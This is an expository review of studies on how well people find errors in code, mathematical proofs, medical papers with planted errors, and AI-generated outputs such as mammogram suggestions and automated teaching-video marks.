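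Baum and colleagues tested a milder version of this idea by varying the order in which reviewers saw the parts of a large code change. In one comparison, 18 developers found a median of 8.7 errors an hour when related parts were close together and 5.5 when they were scattered. The difference was larger among the 11 developers with below-average memory scores (10.1 and 5.3), as one would expect if a good order makes up for limited memory. But neither difference was statistically significant, and two similar comparisons showed no consistent benefit.

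Code written by AI may change how much each of these influences matters. If an AI system rarely makes mistakes within a single line or function, a larger share of the remaining errors will be in how the parts fit together, and working memory may matter more to reviewers than it did with jEdit. AI can also produce 500 lines as easily as 30. A team that accepts changes of that size may miss more errors as a result than it could catch by choosing reviewers with better working memory.

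## Mathematicians and students checking proofs

A mathematical proof is a series of statements showing that a claim, called a theorem, must be true. Someone checking a proof often has to combine information from several lines, as a code reviewer does, but can't run the proof to test it. Researchers call this kind of checking "validation".

Written proofs leave out most of the reasons for their steps, because including them all would make the proofs impractically long. The reader has to notice when a step needs a reason, work out what reason the author had in mind, and decide whether it is sound. For example, a proof might go straight from "n² is odd" to "n is odd" without stating that the square of an even number is always even. A reader who finds the step plausible but never thinks of that reason hasn't checked it.

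The reader must also check that the argument proves the theorem and not its converse, which swaps the condition and the conclusion. Every multiple of 4 is even, but the converse, that every even number is a multiple of 4, is false.

### A flawed proof in four lines

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, collected several attempts by students to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too (n being a positive whole number). One went like this, reworded and with a slip in the last line corrected:

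1. Take any n whose square is a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m, where m is another positive whole number.
3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
4. This equals 3m times 3m, so n is a multiple of 3.

The error is in line 2. Writing n = 3m assumes that n is a multiple of 3, which is what the student had to prove. The algebra in line 3 is correct, but it only shows that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too, which is the converse.

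The theorem is true, but the student's argument doesn't prove it. The same argument with 4 in place of 3 would "prove" that n is a multiple of 4 whenever n² is, which is false because 6² = 36 is a multiple of 4 and 6 isn't. The student could have proved the theorem by noting that if n isn't a multiple of 3, it is one or two more than a multiple of 3. In both cases n² is one more than a multiple of 3, so it isn't a multiple of 3.

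Line 2 looks fine by itself. The reader has to compare the line with the theorem to see the error, so it is a delocalized defect, like the reversed inputs in the column example.

### How often students notice

Selden and Selden showed this argument and three others for the same theorem to eight undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on proofs. One of the four was valid. The interviewer, who also taught the course, asked questions and explained conventions but never said which arguments were proofs.

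On first reading, the students judged 46% of the arguments correctly, which Selden and Selden describe as no better than chance. This figure counts "unsure" as a wrong answer, and it doesn't show that the students were missing errors rather than raising false alarms. They rejected the flawed arguments in 10 of 24 cases, accepted them in 8 and were unsure in 6. None rejected the valid proof, though three were unsure about it.

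By the end of the roughly hour-long interview, 81% of the students' judgments were correct. All eight students accepted the valid proof, and they rejected the flawed arguments in 18 of the 24 cases, up from 10 at first. They could no longer answer "unsure", as they had in six of those cases, but guessing in those six would have raised the number of correct rejections only to about 13. The students can't have become much more intelligent or learned much mathematics in an hour, so some of their early mistakes probably came from not thinking hard enough about the arguments. However, there was no comparison group, and questions from their own teacher may have given them hints.

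The proof of the converse fooled the most students at first, when only two of the eight rejected it. One student called it the easiest of the four to understand. Students often seemed to take a feeling of understanding as a sign that an argument was correct. The only two who recognised that this argument proved the converse were also the only two who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview.

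Counting correct verdicts can overstate students' skill at finding errors. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, describes an earlier experiment in which 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of the six gave a sound mathematical reason.

### The same proofs in front of mathematicians

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave six purported proofs to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University in England. The first four proofs came from Selden and Selden's study. Three of the six have clear mistakes, and the validity of the others is debatable.

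| Purported proof | Main feature | Mathematicians rejecting it (of 12) | Students rejecting it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear mistakes: many errors | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | Valid according to Selden and Selden, but awkwardly written | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | Leaves out the key reason | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | Clear mistake: proves the converse | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | Relies on unstated facts from calculus | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | Clear mistake: one false statement | 12 | 10 |

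The mathematicians rejected the clearly mistaken proofs every time and the other three half the time. The students rejected 48% of the clearly mistaken proofs and 52% of the others, so as a group they showed no ability to tell the two kinds apart.

The sixth proof is about prime numbers that are one more than a multiple of 4, such as 5 and 13. It includes the false statement that any number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. A counterexample is 9, because its only prime factor is 3. Someone who tested the statement on 5 and then on 9 would find the error, yet eight of the 18 students accepted the proof.

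### Where the readers looked

Cameras under the screen recorded where people looked as they read. The two groups took about the same time overall, but the students spent 55% of it on formulae and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups looked at the formulae for about six minutes, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. This supports Selden and Selden's suggestion that students concentrate on surface features such as notation and calculations.

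The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often than the students did, about 79 times per proof compared with 53. Nearly all the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reasons that connect one line to the next.

To test this, they counted how often readers of the sixth proof looked from a line to the one before it and back again. Mathematicians did this about 15 more times at steps that needed a reason than at steps that didn't, while students did it only 5 more times. But six of the eight steps needed a reason, and the comparison seems to use totals, so someone who looked back more often everywhere would also show a larger difference. Eye movements also can't show whether looking back helps people find errors or whether people who know what to look for look back more.

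### What mathematicians do with a doubtful step

Weber asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while checking the four student arguments and up to four harder ones. Seven of them first worked out each argument's structure, mainly by looking at what it assumed, and then checked it line by line. This is a good way to catch an argument that proves the converse of the claim, and all eight rejected the one in the study.

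The mathematicians read 225 statements that they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 at once and another 77 after some thought. Of those 77, they wrote or spoke a full proof for only 15, relied on an informal argument for 33, and just tried examples for 19. To check whether every positive whole number is an odd number multiplied by some power of 2 (possibly 1), one mathematician tried the powers of 2, then some odd numbers, then 6, and accepted the statement.

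Trying examples works well only if the reader knows which ones are likely to expose an error. One mathematician in Weber's study, who worked in analysis, reported having a "big bag of examples and counterexamples" for that field and good intuition about which arguments would work. The study used number theory, where the same person had to check every step because their intuition wasn't reliable. None of the eight mathematicians specialised in number theory, and four couldn't decide whether one step held in a valid proof at advanced undergraduate level. So even professional mathematicians can struggle to check work outside their field, though the study had no number theorists for comparison.

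Mathematicians don't always describe their own reading accurately. Several of Weber's participants said they first read quickly through a proof to get the general idea. But the mathematicians at Loughborough didn't look at the last line until, on average, half their reading time had passed. In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) recorded ten mathematicians reading research papers in their own fields for between 17 and 65 minutes. None skimmed the paper first, although 92% of mathematicians in an earlier survey had said they often skim proofs before reading them closely. These ten were reading to summarise the paper, not to find errors. Anyone designing a course for checkers should therefore observe good checkers at work as well as ask them what they do.

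### When mathematicians disagree

When two mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid, one of them may have missed an error, or they may have different standards for how much a proof can leave unsaid. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) investigated this in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* by asking 109 research mathematicians to judge a single argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it.

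Those who accepted the argument then saw a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, but most didn't change their minds. If they had overlooked an error, many should have changed their verdict once someone pointed it out. Some may have been reluctant to admit a mistake, but different standards seem the better explanation. People who rejected the argument were also more confident than people who accepted it. This fits either explanation, because it's easier to be sure of a specific objection than that no objection exists.

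Weber found clearer evidence of different standards in the third argument, which goes from "n times n is a multiple of 3" straight to "n is a multiple of 3". This step follows from a well-known theorem about prime numbers. All eight mathematicians noticed that the student hadn't mentioned the theorem, but they disagreed about whether the student needed to. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it and one said that it depended on what the student's class had already proved.

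Such disagreements may be limited to particular kinds of argument. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians agreed strongly about typical proofs but disagreed about an argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer.

Standards can also depend on who wrote the proof. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said they would be readier to assume that a strange step was wrong if a student had written it. They would therefore have a higher threshold for objecting to a colleague's work, which saves time but makes it easier for a respected author's mistakes to get through. (Formal proof checkers, programs that accept only fully spelled-out steps, apply the same standard to everyone, including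 an AI.)

Some arguments therefore have no agreed answer to mark students against. A student who rejects the third argument might have found the gap or might just be suspicious, and mathematicians disagree on whether rejecting it is right. The clearly mistaken proofs are a much better test of skill at checking.

### Teaching students to supply the reasons

Self-explanation training teaches people to explain each line of a text to themselves, including how it follows from earlier lines. The mathematicians seemed to be doing something similar when they looked back and forth. *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) describes a series of experiments by Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) in which students learned the method from a short booklet. The students then understood proofs better, both in the laboratory and in the classroom, and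 read them more as experts do.

These gains were in comprehension, which differs from finding errors. A student could get better at comprehension questions, such as where a correct proof uses a particular assumption, and still accept a proof of a theorem's converse as a proof of the theorem. Training that makes people look for the reason behind each step should help them notice when a step has none, but that needs testing with flawed proofs.

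Giving students the reasons for each step in a proof seems to work less well than making them find the reasons themselves. Roy and colleagues tested "e-Proofs", which explain each line with spoken commentary and highlighting. Of 49 students, 21 studied an e-Proof and 28 studied the same proof on paper without explanations. The two groups did about equally well on a test straight afterwards. Two weeks later, the e-Proof group's average had fallen by 2.8 points out of 18, compared with 1.3 for the other group. In a second study, eye movements suggested that students using an e-Proof put less effort into the proof when the commentary wasn't playing.

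Some students also have habits that would be easy to change. Roy and colleagues cite one study in which students missed a serious fault because they hadn't read the theorem before starting the proof. In another, many undergraduates believed they should be able to understand a proof within 15 minutes, without having to work out any extra reasons.

Students can learn at least part of mathematicians' way of reading from a short booklet, which can't plausibly have raised their general intelligence. Intelligence therefore can't explain the whole difference in how the two groups read, but it may still explain a lot of the difference in how many errors they find. A student who looks for the right reason may not be able to think of it, or may accept a bad one.

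### Ability, knowledge and practice at once

The mathematicians had been through many more years of selection for mathematical ability than the students, knew far more mathematics, and had spent years writing, marking and refereeing proofs, so comparing the two groups can't show how much each predictor matters. All 12 mathematicians rejected every clearly mistaken proof, so the results also can't explain why some mathematicians check better than others, though harder proofs might have revealed differences between them.

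None of these studies tested whether people with better reasoning ability or working memory caught more flawed proofs, so there is no correlation to compare with the 0.37 between working memory and finding delocalized errors in code.

*How Do We Read Formal Claims?* (Ahmad, Karas and colleagues, 2023) asked 34 computing students to check seven proofs about algorithms, in which the researchers had planted common mistakes. The students picked the mistake from several options, including "no mistake". Those who had taken more theory courses and passed a screening question did no better than the others. But with so few students, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

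Ahmad and colleagues also found no evidence that students' ratings of their own experience predicted success. Kendall's τ was 0.21, roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.32. That is nearly as strong as the link between professional experience and errors found in jEdit, so a larger study might well have found that experience matters.

The more successful students switched their attention more often between the parts of the screen, which showed the algorithm, a diagram, the proof and the possible answers. This resembles the difference between mathematicians and students at Loughborough, but the people compared here had much more similar training. The switching could be a habit that anyone can learn, or it could result from better reasoning, since a student who suspects a contradiction has a reason to look back. Testing the same students on reasoning and on the relevant mathematics would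 help to separate these explanations.

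## Scientists reviewing papers with planted errors

Editors of scientific journals usually ask a few researchers to review a paper before accepting it. Checking a proof often takes only logic, but these reviewers also have to judge whether the way the data were collected and analysed supports the conclusions. Most experiments on how well reviewers do this come from medicine, where editors have planted errors in reports of clinical trials and sent the reports to their own reviewers.

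### Three flawed papers at the *BMJ*

The largest experiment took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. They sent the reports, several months apart, to about 600 reviewers who had agreed to take part. After the first report, one group had a day of training, another got a training package to work through at home, and a control group got neither.

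The reviewers missed most of the errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, report that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Reviewers found a smaller share of the minor errors, about one of the five in each paper, according to Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*.

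Some reviewers found far more errors than others. Houghton gives an SD of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so a reviewer one SD above the average found four or five of the nine. If all reviewers had been equally likely to find each error, luck alone would have produced a variance of about 1.8 (9 × 0.287 × 0.713). The actual variance was 3.6, so about half of it probably reflects real differences between reviewers. Intelligence, knowledge and effort could all have contributed, but the experiment included no test of ability or knowledge that could separate them.

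Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting the paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Randomisation is biased if, for example, a hospital assigns patients to treatments by the day they arrive. Staff then know which treatment the next patient will get and can steer healthier patients towards one treatment. Spotting this takes only the general knowledge of how trials work that any course on the subject teaches.

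Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. For instance, a reviewer has to know the earlier research to notice that a paper misrepresents it. Few of these reviewers would have known it, because Schroter and colleagues deliberately chose trials about medical records and communication, which are relevant to every branch of medicine but are few doctors' speciality. Specialists reviewing papers in their own field might catch more of these errors.

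### What a short course adds

Training helped at first. On the second paper, two to three months after the training, reviewers who had used the package at home found 3.14 major errors on average and those who had attended the training day found 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the control group. The gain from the package was one error, or about half an SD. The improvement on this paper was clearly significant, although Houghton writes that training produced no significant improvement.

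On the third paper, about six months later, the two trained groups found an average of 3.37 and 3.18 errors, and the control group found 2.71. Schroter and colleagues conclude that the benefit was no longer apparent, because the difference wasn't significant after they adjusted for earlier scores and the number of comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of ten randomised trials, is slightly more positive. It reports 3.25 errors for trained reviewers and 2.7 for untrained ones, with a plausible range of 0.20 to 0.90 for the difference. These figures seem to come from the same third paper, so they don't independently confirm the result, but they suggest that some of the gain may have lasted.

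Part of the gain may also have come from reviewers becoming quicker to object. On the second paper, 92% of the package group and 84% of the other trained group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. Because all the test papers deserved rejection and the scores didn't count objections to correct parts, a course that only made people more suspicious would have looked successful.

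About four in five of the reviewers who trained expected their reviews to improve. Editors rated the reviews only slightly better after the training package, and the improvement didn't last. Cochrane also concludes that training may have little or no effect on how editors and others rate the quality of reviews, though most of the trials were small. Schroter and colleagues note that earlier research had linked extended training in statistics and epidemiology (the study of disease in populations) with better reviewing. They suggest trying something between a one-day workshop and a one-year postgraduate course.

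### Reviewers who stop early

In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues tested reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with a fictitious trial, which claimed that the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent the paper to 262 reviewers, of whom 203 returned a review. Sullivan (2024), in *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how might AI help?*, reproduces the results:

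| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

Overall, the reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, and 68% of reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. To notice this, a reviewer has to compare two parts of the paper, as with a delocalized defect in code. The two rates are similar, so this experiment gives no sign that such errors are harder to find in a research paper than other major errors.

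Reviewers who recommended rejection found the most errors, but their counts may understate how many they could have found, because a reviewer who has already found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, admits to stopping early in one of the letters by Greenhalgh and Wells to *Times Higher Education*. She had unknowingly taken part in an earlier *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors, in which no reviewer found more than five. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more detail, but they never asked.

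Stopping early can't explain all the missed errors. Reviewers who wanted the migraine paper accepted or revised had no such reason to stop, yet together they found only 27% of the major errors. Reviewers also miss real mistakes. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) cites research that found 18% of the statistical results in psychology journals were reported incorrectly.

Stopping early also makes it harder to find out what good reviewers have in common. An expert who sees three fatal flaws in ten minutes and stops gets the same score as someone who finds three after two hours and can't find any more. If the most able reviewers are the quickest to stop, intelligence and knowledge will correlate less with the number of errors found than with the ability to find errors. Researchers could avoid this by paying reviewers for each error they find and penalizing false objections.

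### When reviewers like the result

Reviewers can also find fewer errors in a paper because of its conclusion. The European Association of Science Editors' *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* summarises a 2010 experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Some reviewed a trial in which the treatment worked, while others reviewed an otherwise identical version that found no difference between treatments.

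Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference and were less likely to recommend publishing it. They also gave its methods lower scores, although the methods sections were identical. Reviewers were randomly assigned to a version, so the two groups should have been about equally intelligent and knowledgeable. The welcome result must have made people search less carefully or excuse more of what they found. An editor could ask reviewers to judge the methods before seeing the results, though this experiment didn't test that.

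Knowing who wrote the paper seems to matter less. In the *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors, reviewers commented on about two of them whether or not they knew who had written the paper. Having to sign their reports also made no difference. Most of the mathematicians in Weber's study said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's, but the *BMJ* reviewers all read the same professional paper.

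### Who reviews well

Ordinary papers don't contain planted errors, so researchers usually rely on editors' ratings of the reviews. These ratings are a reasonable but rough substitute. Among 124 reviewers who also read a fictitious paper with planted errors, the average rating editors gave a reviewer correlated 0.53 with the number of errors the reviewer reported.

Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, asked 306 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* about their backgrounds and compared the answers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Academic rank, leading a funded research project and training in critical appraisal (how to judge the quality of a study) didn't predict better reviews. People at university-run hospitals wrote somewhat better reviews, as did people who had finished their medical training less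 than ten years earlier, though the second result was found before the researchers allowed for other differences. All the characteristics together predicted quality barely better than guessing, which gives an area under the curve of 0.5. The area was 0.52 for telling acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones and 0.53 for telling excellent reviews from satisfactory ones.

Callaham and Tercier also summarise the few earlier studies. In one at the *BMJ*, published by Black and colleagues in 1998, being under 40 and having training in epidemiology or statistics both predicted better reviews. Academic posts, publications, membership of editorial boards and reviewers' own estimates of the time they spent on the review did not. These two factors, age and training, explained only 2% of the variance in review quality.

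That 2% looks slightly less negligible given how much the same person's reviews vary. At the emergency medicine journal, ratings of different reviews by the same reviewer correlated at 0.44. If the correlation is the same at the *BMJ*, lasting differences between reviewers account for at most 44% of the variance, and age and statistical training explain about 5% of those differences.

Evans and colleagues found much stronger predictors in a study of 201 reviewers for an internal medicine journal. They estimated that reviewers had an 87% chance of writing a good review if they were under 40, came from a top institution, were known personally to the editor and didn't know who had written the paper. For reviewers with none of these characteristics, the chance was 7%. But only 4% of the reviewers had all four, and the editor may have known some of them because they wrote good reviews.

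Seniority may even predict worse reviews. In a study from the 1980s that Callaham and Tercier describe, reviewers with high rank and a reputation as leaders in their field wrote the smallest proportion of good reviews and most often refused to review. They may have had less time.

Reviewers don't seem to improve with practice either. Times Higher Education's *Time and experience are no friends of peer review* reports that Callaham and McCulloch analysed editors' ratings of almost 15,000 reviews at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* over 14 years. After adjusting for how strict each editor was, they found that 92% of the reviewers got worse. Science News' *Peer review* puts the decline at about 0.04 points a year on a five-point scale. Callaham thought an editor would notice a drop of about half a point, which would take more than 12 years at that rate. About 1% of reviewers improved notably.

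Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010) lists several causes that Callaham and McCulloch considered for reviewers' falling ratings. Reviewers' thinking may decline with age, their knowledge may go out of date, they may make up their minds too soon, or they may pay less attention to the journal's instructions. The first would be indirect evidence that general ability matters to reviewing, but the ratings don't distinguish between these causes. Editors may also have become more demanding over the 14 years. The journal also stops using reviewers who regularly get poor ratings, so those who stay will include some whose early reviews were good by luck, and their later ratings will tend to fall.

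None of these studies measured reviewers' intelligence or tested their knowledge. They relied on degrees, job titles and years of experience, which are poor proxies for knowledge in other kinds of work. The reviewers were also a narrow group, since nearly all were doctors or researchers and the journals had already dropped some of the worst reviewers. So either intelligence or knowledge could still have a substantial effect on who finds errors, despite the weak correlations.

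*Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* provides some more direct evidence that specialist knowledge helps. In this randomised trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, adding a statistician to the usual reviewers led to better reporting, though part of the benefit could have come from having one more reviewer.

### Beginners with a structured tool

Reviewers often fail to check whether a paper reports everything readers need to judge a trial. CONSORT, a widely used guideline, lists what a trial report should include, such as how the researchers randomised patients and what harm the treatment did. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested whether beginners could take over this check.

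A study of COBPeer, a tool for reviewing reports of randomised trials, recruited 119 researchers, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed such a report. Each took a short online course with feedback, then spent up to half an hour using the tool on one real manuscript. COBPeer breaks eight parts of the CONSORT guideline into specific points, and the reviewer records whether the paper reports each one. The reviewer also compares the paper with the trial's public registration to see whether the trial's researchers switched the primary outcome, the main result they had said they would measure, since a switch can hide a disappointing result.

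Chauvin and colleagues compared the answers with the reviews that the journals had already received for the same manuscripts, from 2.5 reviewers on average. Two experienced researchers judged each manuscript to establish the right answers. The table converts the results into the measures used for other kinds of checking:

| | Beginners with COBPeer | Usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: hit rate | 86% | 20% |
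| Incomplete reporting: false-alarm rate | 39% | 23% |
| Incomplete reporting: d′ | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Switched outcome: hit rate | 61% | 11% |
| Switched outcome: false-alarm rate | 23% | 2% |
| Switched outcome: d′ | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The beginners were much better at telling incomplete reporting from complete reporting than the usual reviewers, who were no more likely to complain when reporting was incomplete than when it was complete. On switched outcomes, the two groups had similar d′, and the beginners seem to have caught more mainly because they were readier to object. That comparison is very rough because the usual reviewers raised the issue in only six papers.

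The beginners' false alarms came mostly from a few parts of the guideline. When checking whether a paper gave the trial's registration, they caught 89% of the omissions with only 5% false alarms. But when checking the reporting of harm to patients, they objected to 97% of the incomplete reports and 92% of the complete ones. A tool can evidently direct people to the right part of a paper without enabling them to judge whether it is good enough.

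The study wasn't a randomised trial, and the conditions favoured the beginners. They had a single task, special training and a tool that prompted them at every step, while nobody had specifically asked the usual reviewers to check the reporting. Some of the usual reviewers' "false alarms" may also have been sensible requests for more detail, because the experts counted a part as incomplete only if the omission would seriously hinder someone reviewing the evidence. The comparison therefore shows that people with little experience can do well on a narrow task when someone has worked out in advance what they should look for, but not that beginners are better reviewers than experienced scientists.

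Reminding reviewers to use a checklist probably isn't enough. Cochrane found two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers reminders to check items on a reporting checklist. The reminders had little or no effect on how complete the papers were. COBPeer's users had to answer every question, which may be why it worked better. However, the two reminder trials measured changes in the papers rather than what reviewers noticed.

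Chauvin and colleagues suggest having junior researchers check the reporting first, so that senior reviewers can focus on questions that need their expertise. On average, the junior researchers found about three of the 3.5 real problems in each manuscript but also raised about two false ones, so someone would still have to check their objections.

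## People checking the output of AI

People who check work done with AI are often given an answer to judge. A radiologist sees a scan and a program's reading of it, and a mathematician sees a theorem followed by pages of AI-written proof. Deciding whether such an answer is wrong is a different task from answering the question. A checker may notice that the answer contradicts itself or fails in a simple case without being able to work out the right one. Checkers who could work it out may not try after seeing the AI's answer.

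### Radiologists given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a study from 2023, tested it on 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and put each into a standard category. Next to each mammogram they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product. In fact there was no such product, and the researchers controlled which suggestions were right. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

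| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists beat the least experienced by less than 3 percentage points when the suggestion was right, and by nearly 26 when it was wrong. A hospital that compared its staff while they used a reliable AI could conclude that experience hardly matters, and not discover the mistake until the AI failed. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Both columns show readings made with a suggestion, so the gap between them may come partly from right suggestions helping people, as well as from wrong ones misleading them.

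*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as normal when they worked alone and only 23% when they saw the AI's finding. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings, apparently by three people, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference.

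A study of trainee radiologists suggests that training in a particular task helps protect people from being misled by AI errors in that task. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading estimates from a language model nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on breast cancers. Advanced trainees, who had all completed a dedicated period in breast imaging, did about as well with wrong estimates as with right ones. They also had more general experience, so the breast training may not fully explain the difference. Even with correct estimates, the early-stage trainees put only 44% of the cancers into the right category, so trusting the AI too much can't explain all their mistakes.

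A wrong all-clear from AI can also make people search less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median hit rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

In this field of research, experience predicts resistance to bad advice better than it predicts most other kinds of performance. But the studies compare beginners with specialists, so they don't show that a radiologist with thirty years' experience resists bad advice better than one with ten. In ordinary jobs, too, experience predicts performance over the first few years. Sorting people by experience also doesn't show whether the specialists resisted because they knew more, reasoned better or were more confident.

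### Teachers checking an AI's marks

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, counted false alarms as well as hits. EduPanel is an AI system that marks teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and the use of examples. Twelve people with degrees and teaching experience marked 12 videos on ten of these qualities. They then saw the AI's marks and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each mark. The researchers had changed some of these marks by at least two points. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

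If a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 for agreement counts as an objection, the raters caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct marks. This gives

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13

The raters' d′ of 1.13 is near the bottom of the range for radiologists reading chest X-rays without a time limit. The area under the curve was 0.77, close to the 0.79 that this d′ would produce under the usual bell-curve assumptions. The raters could have caught more errors by being more suspicious, but with the same d′, catching 80% would have meant objecting to about 39% of the correct marks.

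The value of an objection also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment, about 59% of objections were justified, because about a quarter of the marks in this comparison were planted errors. If only 50 of 1,000 marks were wrong, the same raters would catch 22 of the errors and object to 95 of the 950 correct marks, so just 19% of their objections would be justified. As AI gets more accurate, checkers with the same skill will spend more of their time on false alarms, and may well stop objecting.

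The raters caught 29% of the errors that moved a mark by two points and 55% of those that moved it by four. A four-point error turns the worst possible mark into the best or the reverse, and they still missed nearly half of these. (An error can look smaller than it is if the quality itself is a matter of opinion, and the raters' own marks agreed only moderately.)

Dong and colleagues used only planted errors that could be checked against the video without outside knowledge. One of the videos suggests that errors requiring such knowledge might have been much harder to detect. Its narration says that cells copy their DNA in prophase I, an early stage of the cell division called meiosis, but they copy it before the division starts. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. Any of the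 raters could have looked up the right answer in a minute, but nothing in the narration gave them a reason to doubt it.

### Errors in fluent writing

Readers often use the quality of the writing to decide how closely to check it. This is fairly sensible when a person wrote the text, because someone who explains a hard argument clearly probably understands it and is unlikely to have got the easy parts wrong. Both inferences are less safe when an AI wrote it.

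In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students to propose theories about which academic papers discuss race or gender inequality. Raters who didn't know who had written each theory scored the AI theories higher for quality. These higher scores were partly justified, because the models predicted the patterns in the data at least as well as individual people did on most of the tasks. The AI theories were also more elaborate, but the extra complexity wasn't associated with more accurate predictions, so raters couldn't rely on it as a sign that a theory was correct.

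AI can also fail on tasks that people find easy and succeed on much harder ones, a pattern known as the jagged frontier. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to this. They showed 577 Americans an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with errors in either the simplest or the most complex ones, then let them bid for the chance to use it. People who had seen more errors bid less, but they bid about the same whether the errors were in simple diagrams ($0.23) or complex ones ($0.25). The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not success at finding its errors, but a checker who gives no extra weight to errors on easy tasks might skim the simple parts of a document, where AI can still go wrong.

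*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) gives examples of errors in AI-written mathematics. It reports that an AI agent, drafting a mathematical document for the proof-checking program Isabelle, found the right concepts and produced plausible proofs, which held up when they were later formalised. But the agent was persistently imprecise. Definitions were missing or slightly wrong, some assumptions were wrong, and there were a few errors of logic. The agent reviewed its own work but missed many of these errors, which only the human expert found.

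A slightly wrong definition is a different kind of failure from the student's proof of the converse, which had correct algebra but the wrong overall argument. To find the error, a reader has to either know the right definition, which takes knowledge of the field, or compare the definition with the way the proof uses it 20 pages later. Making that comparison resembles looking for a delocalized defect in code, so working memory might help.

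Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, used an AI system called OSVerify to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each about a central problem in mathematics. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

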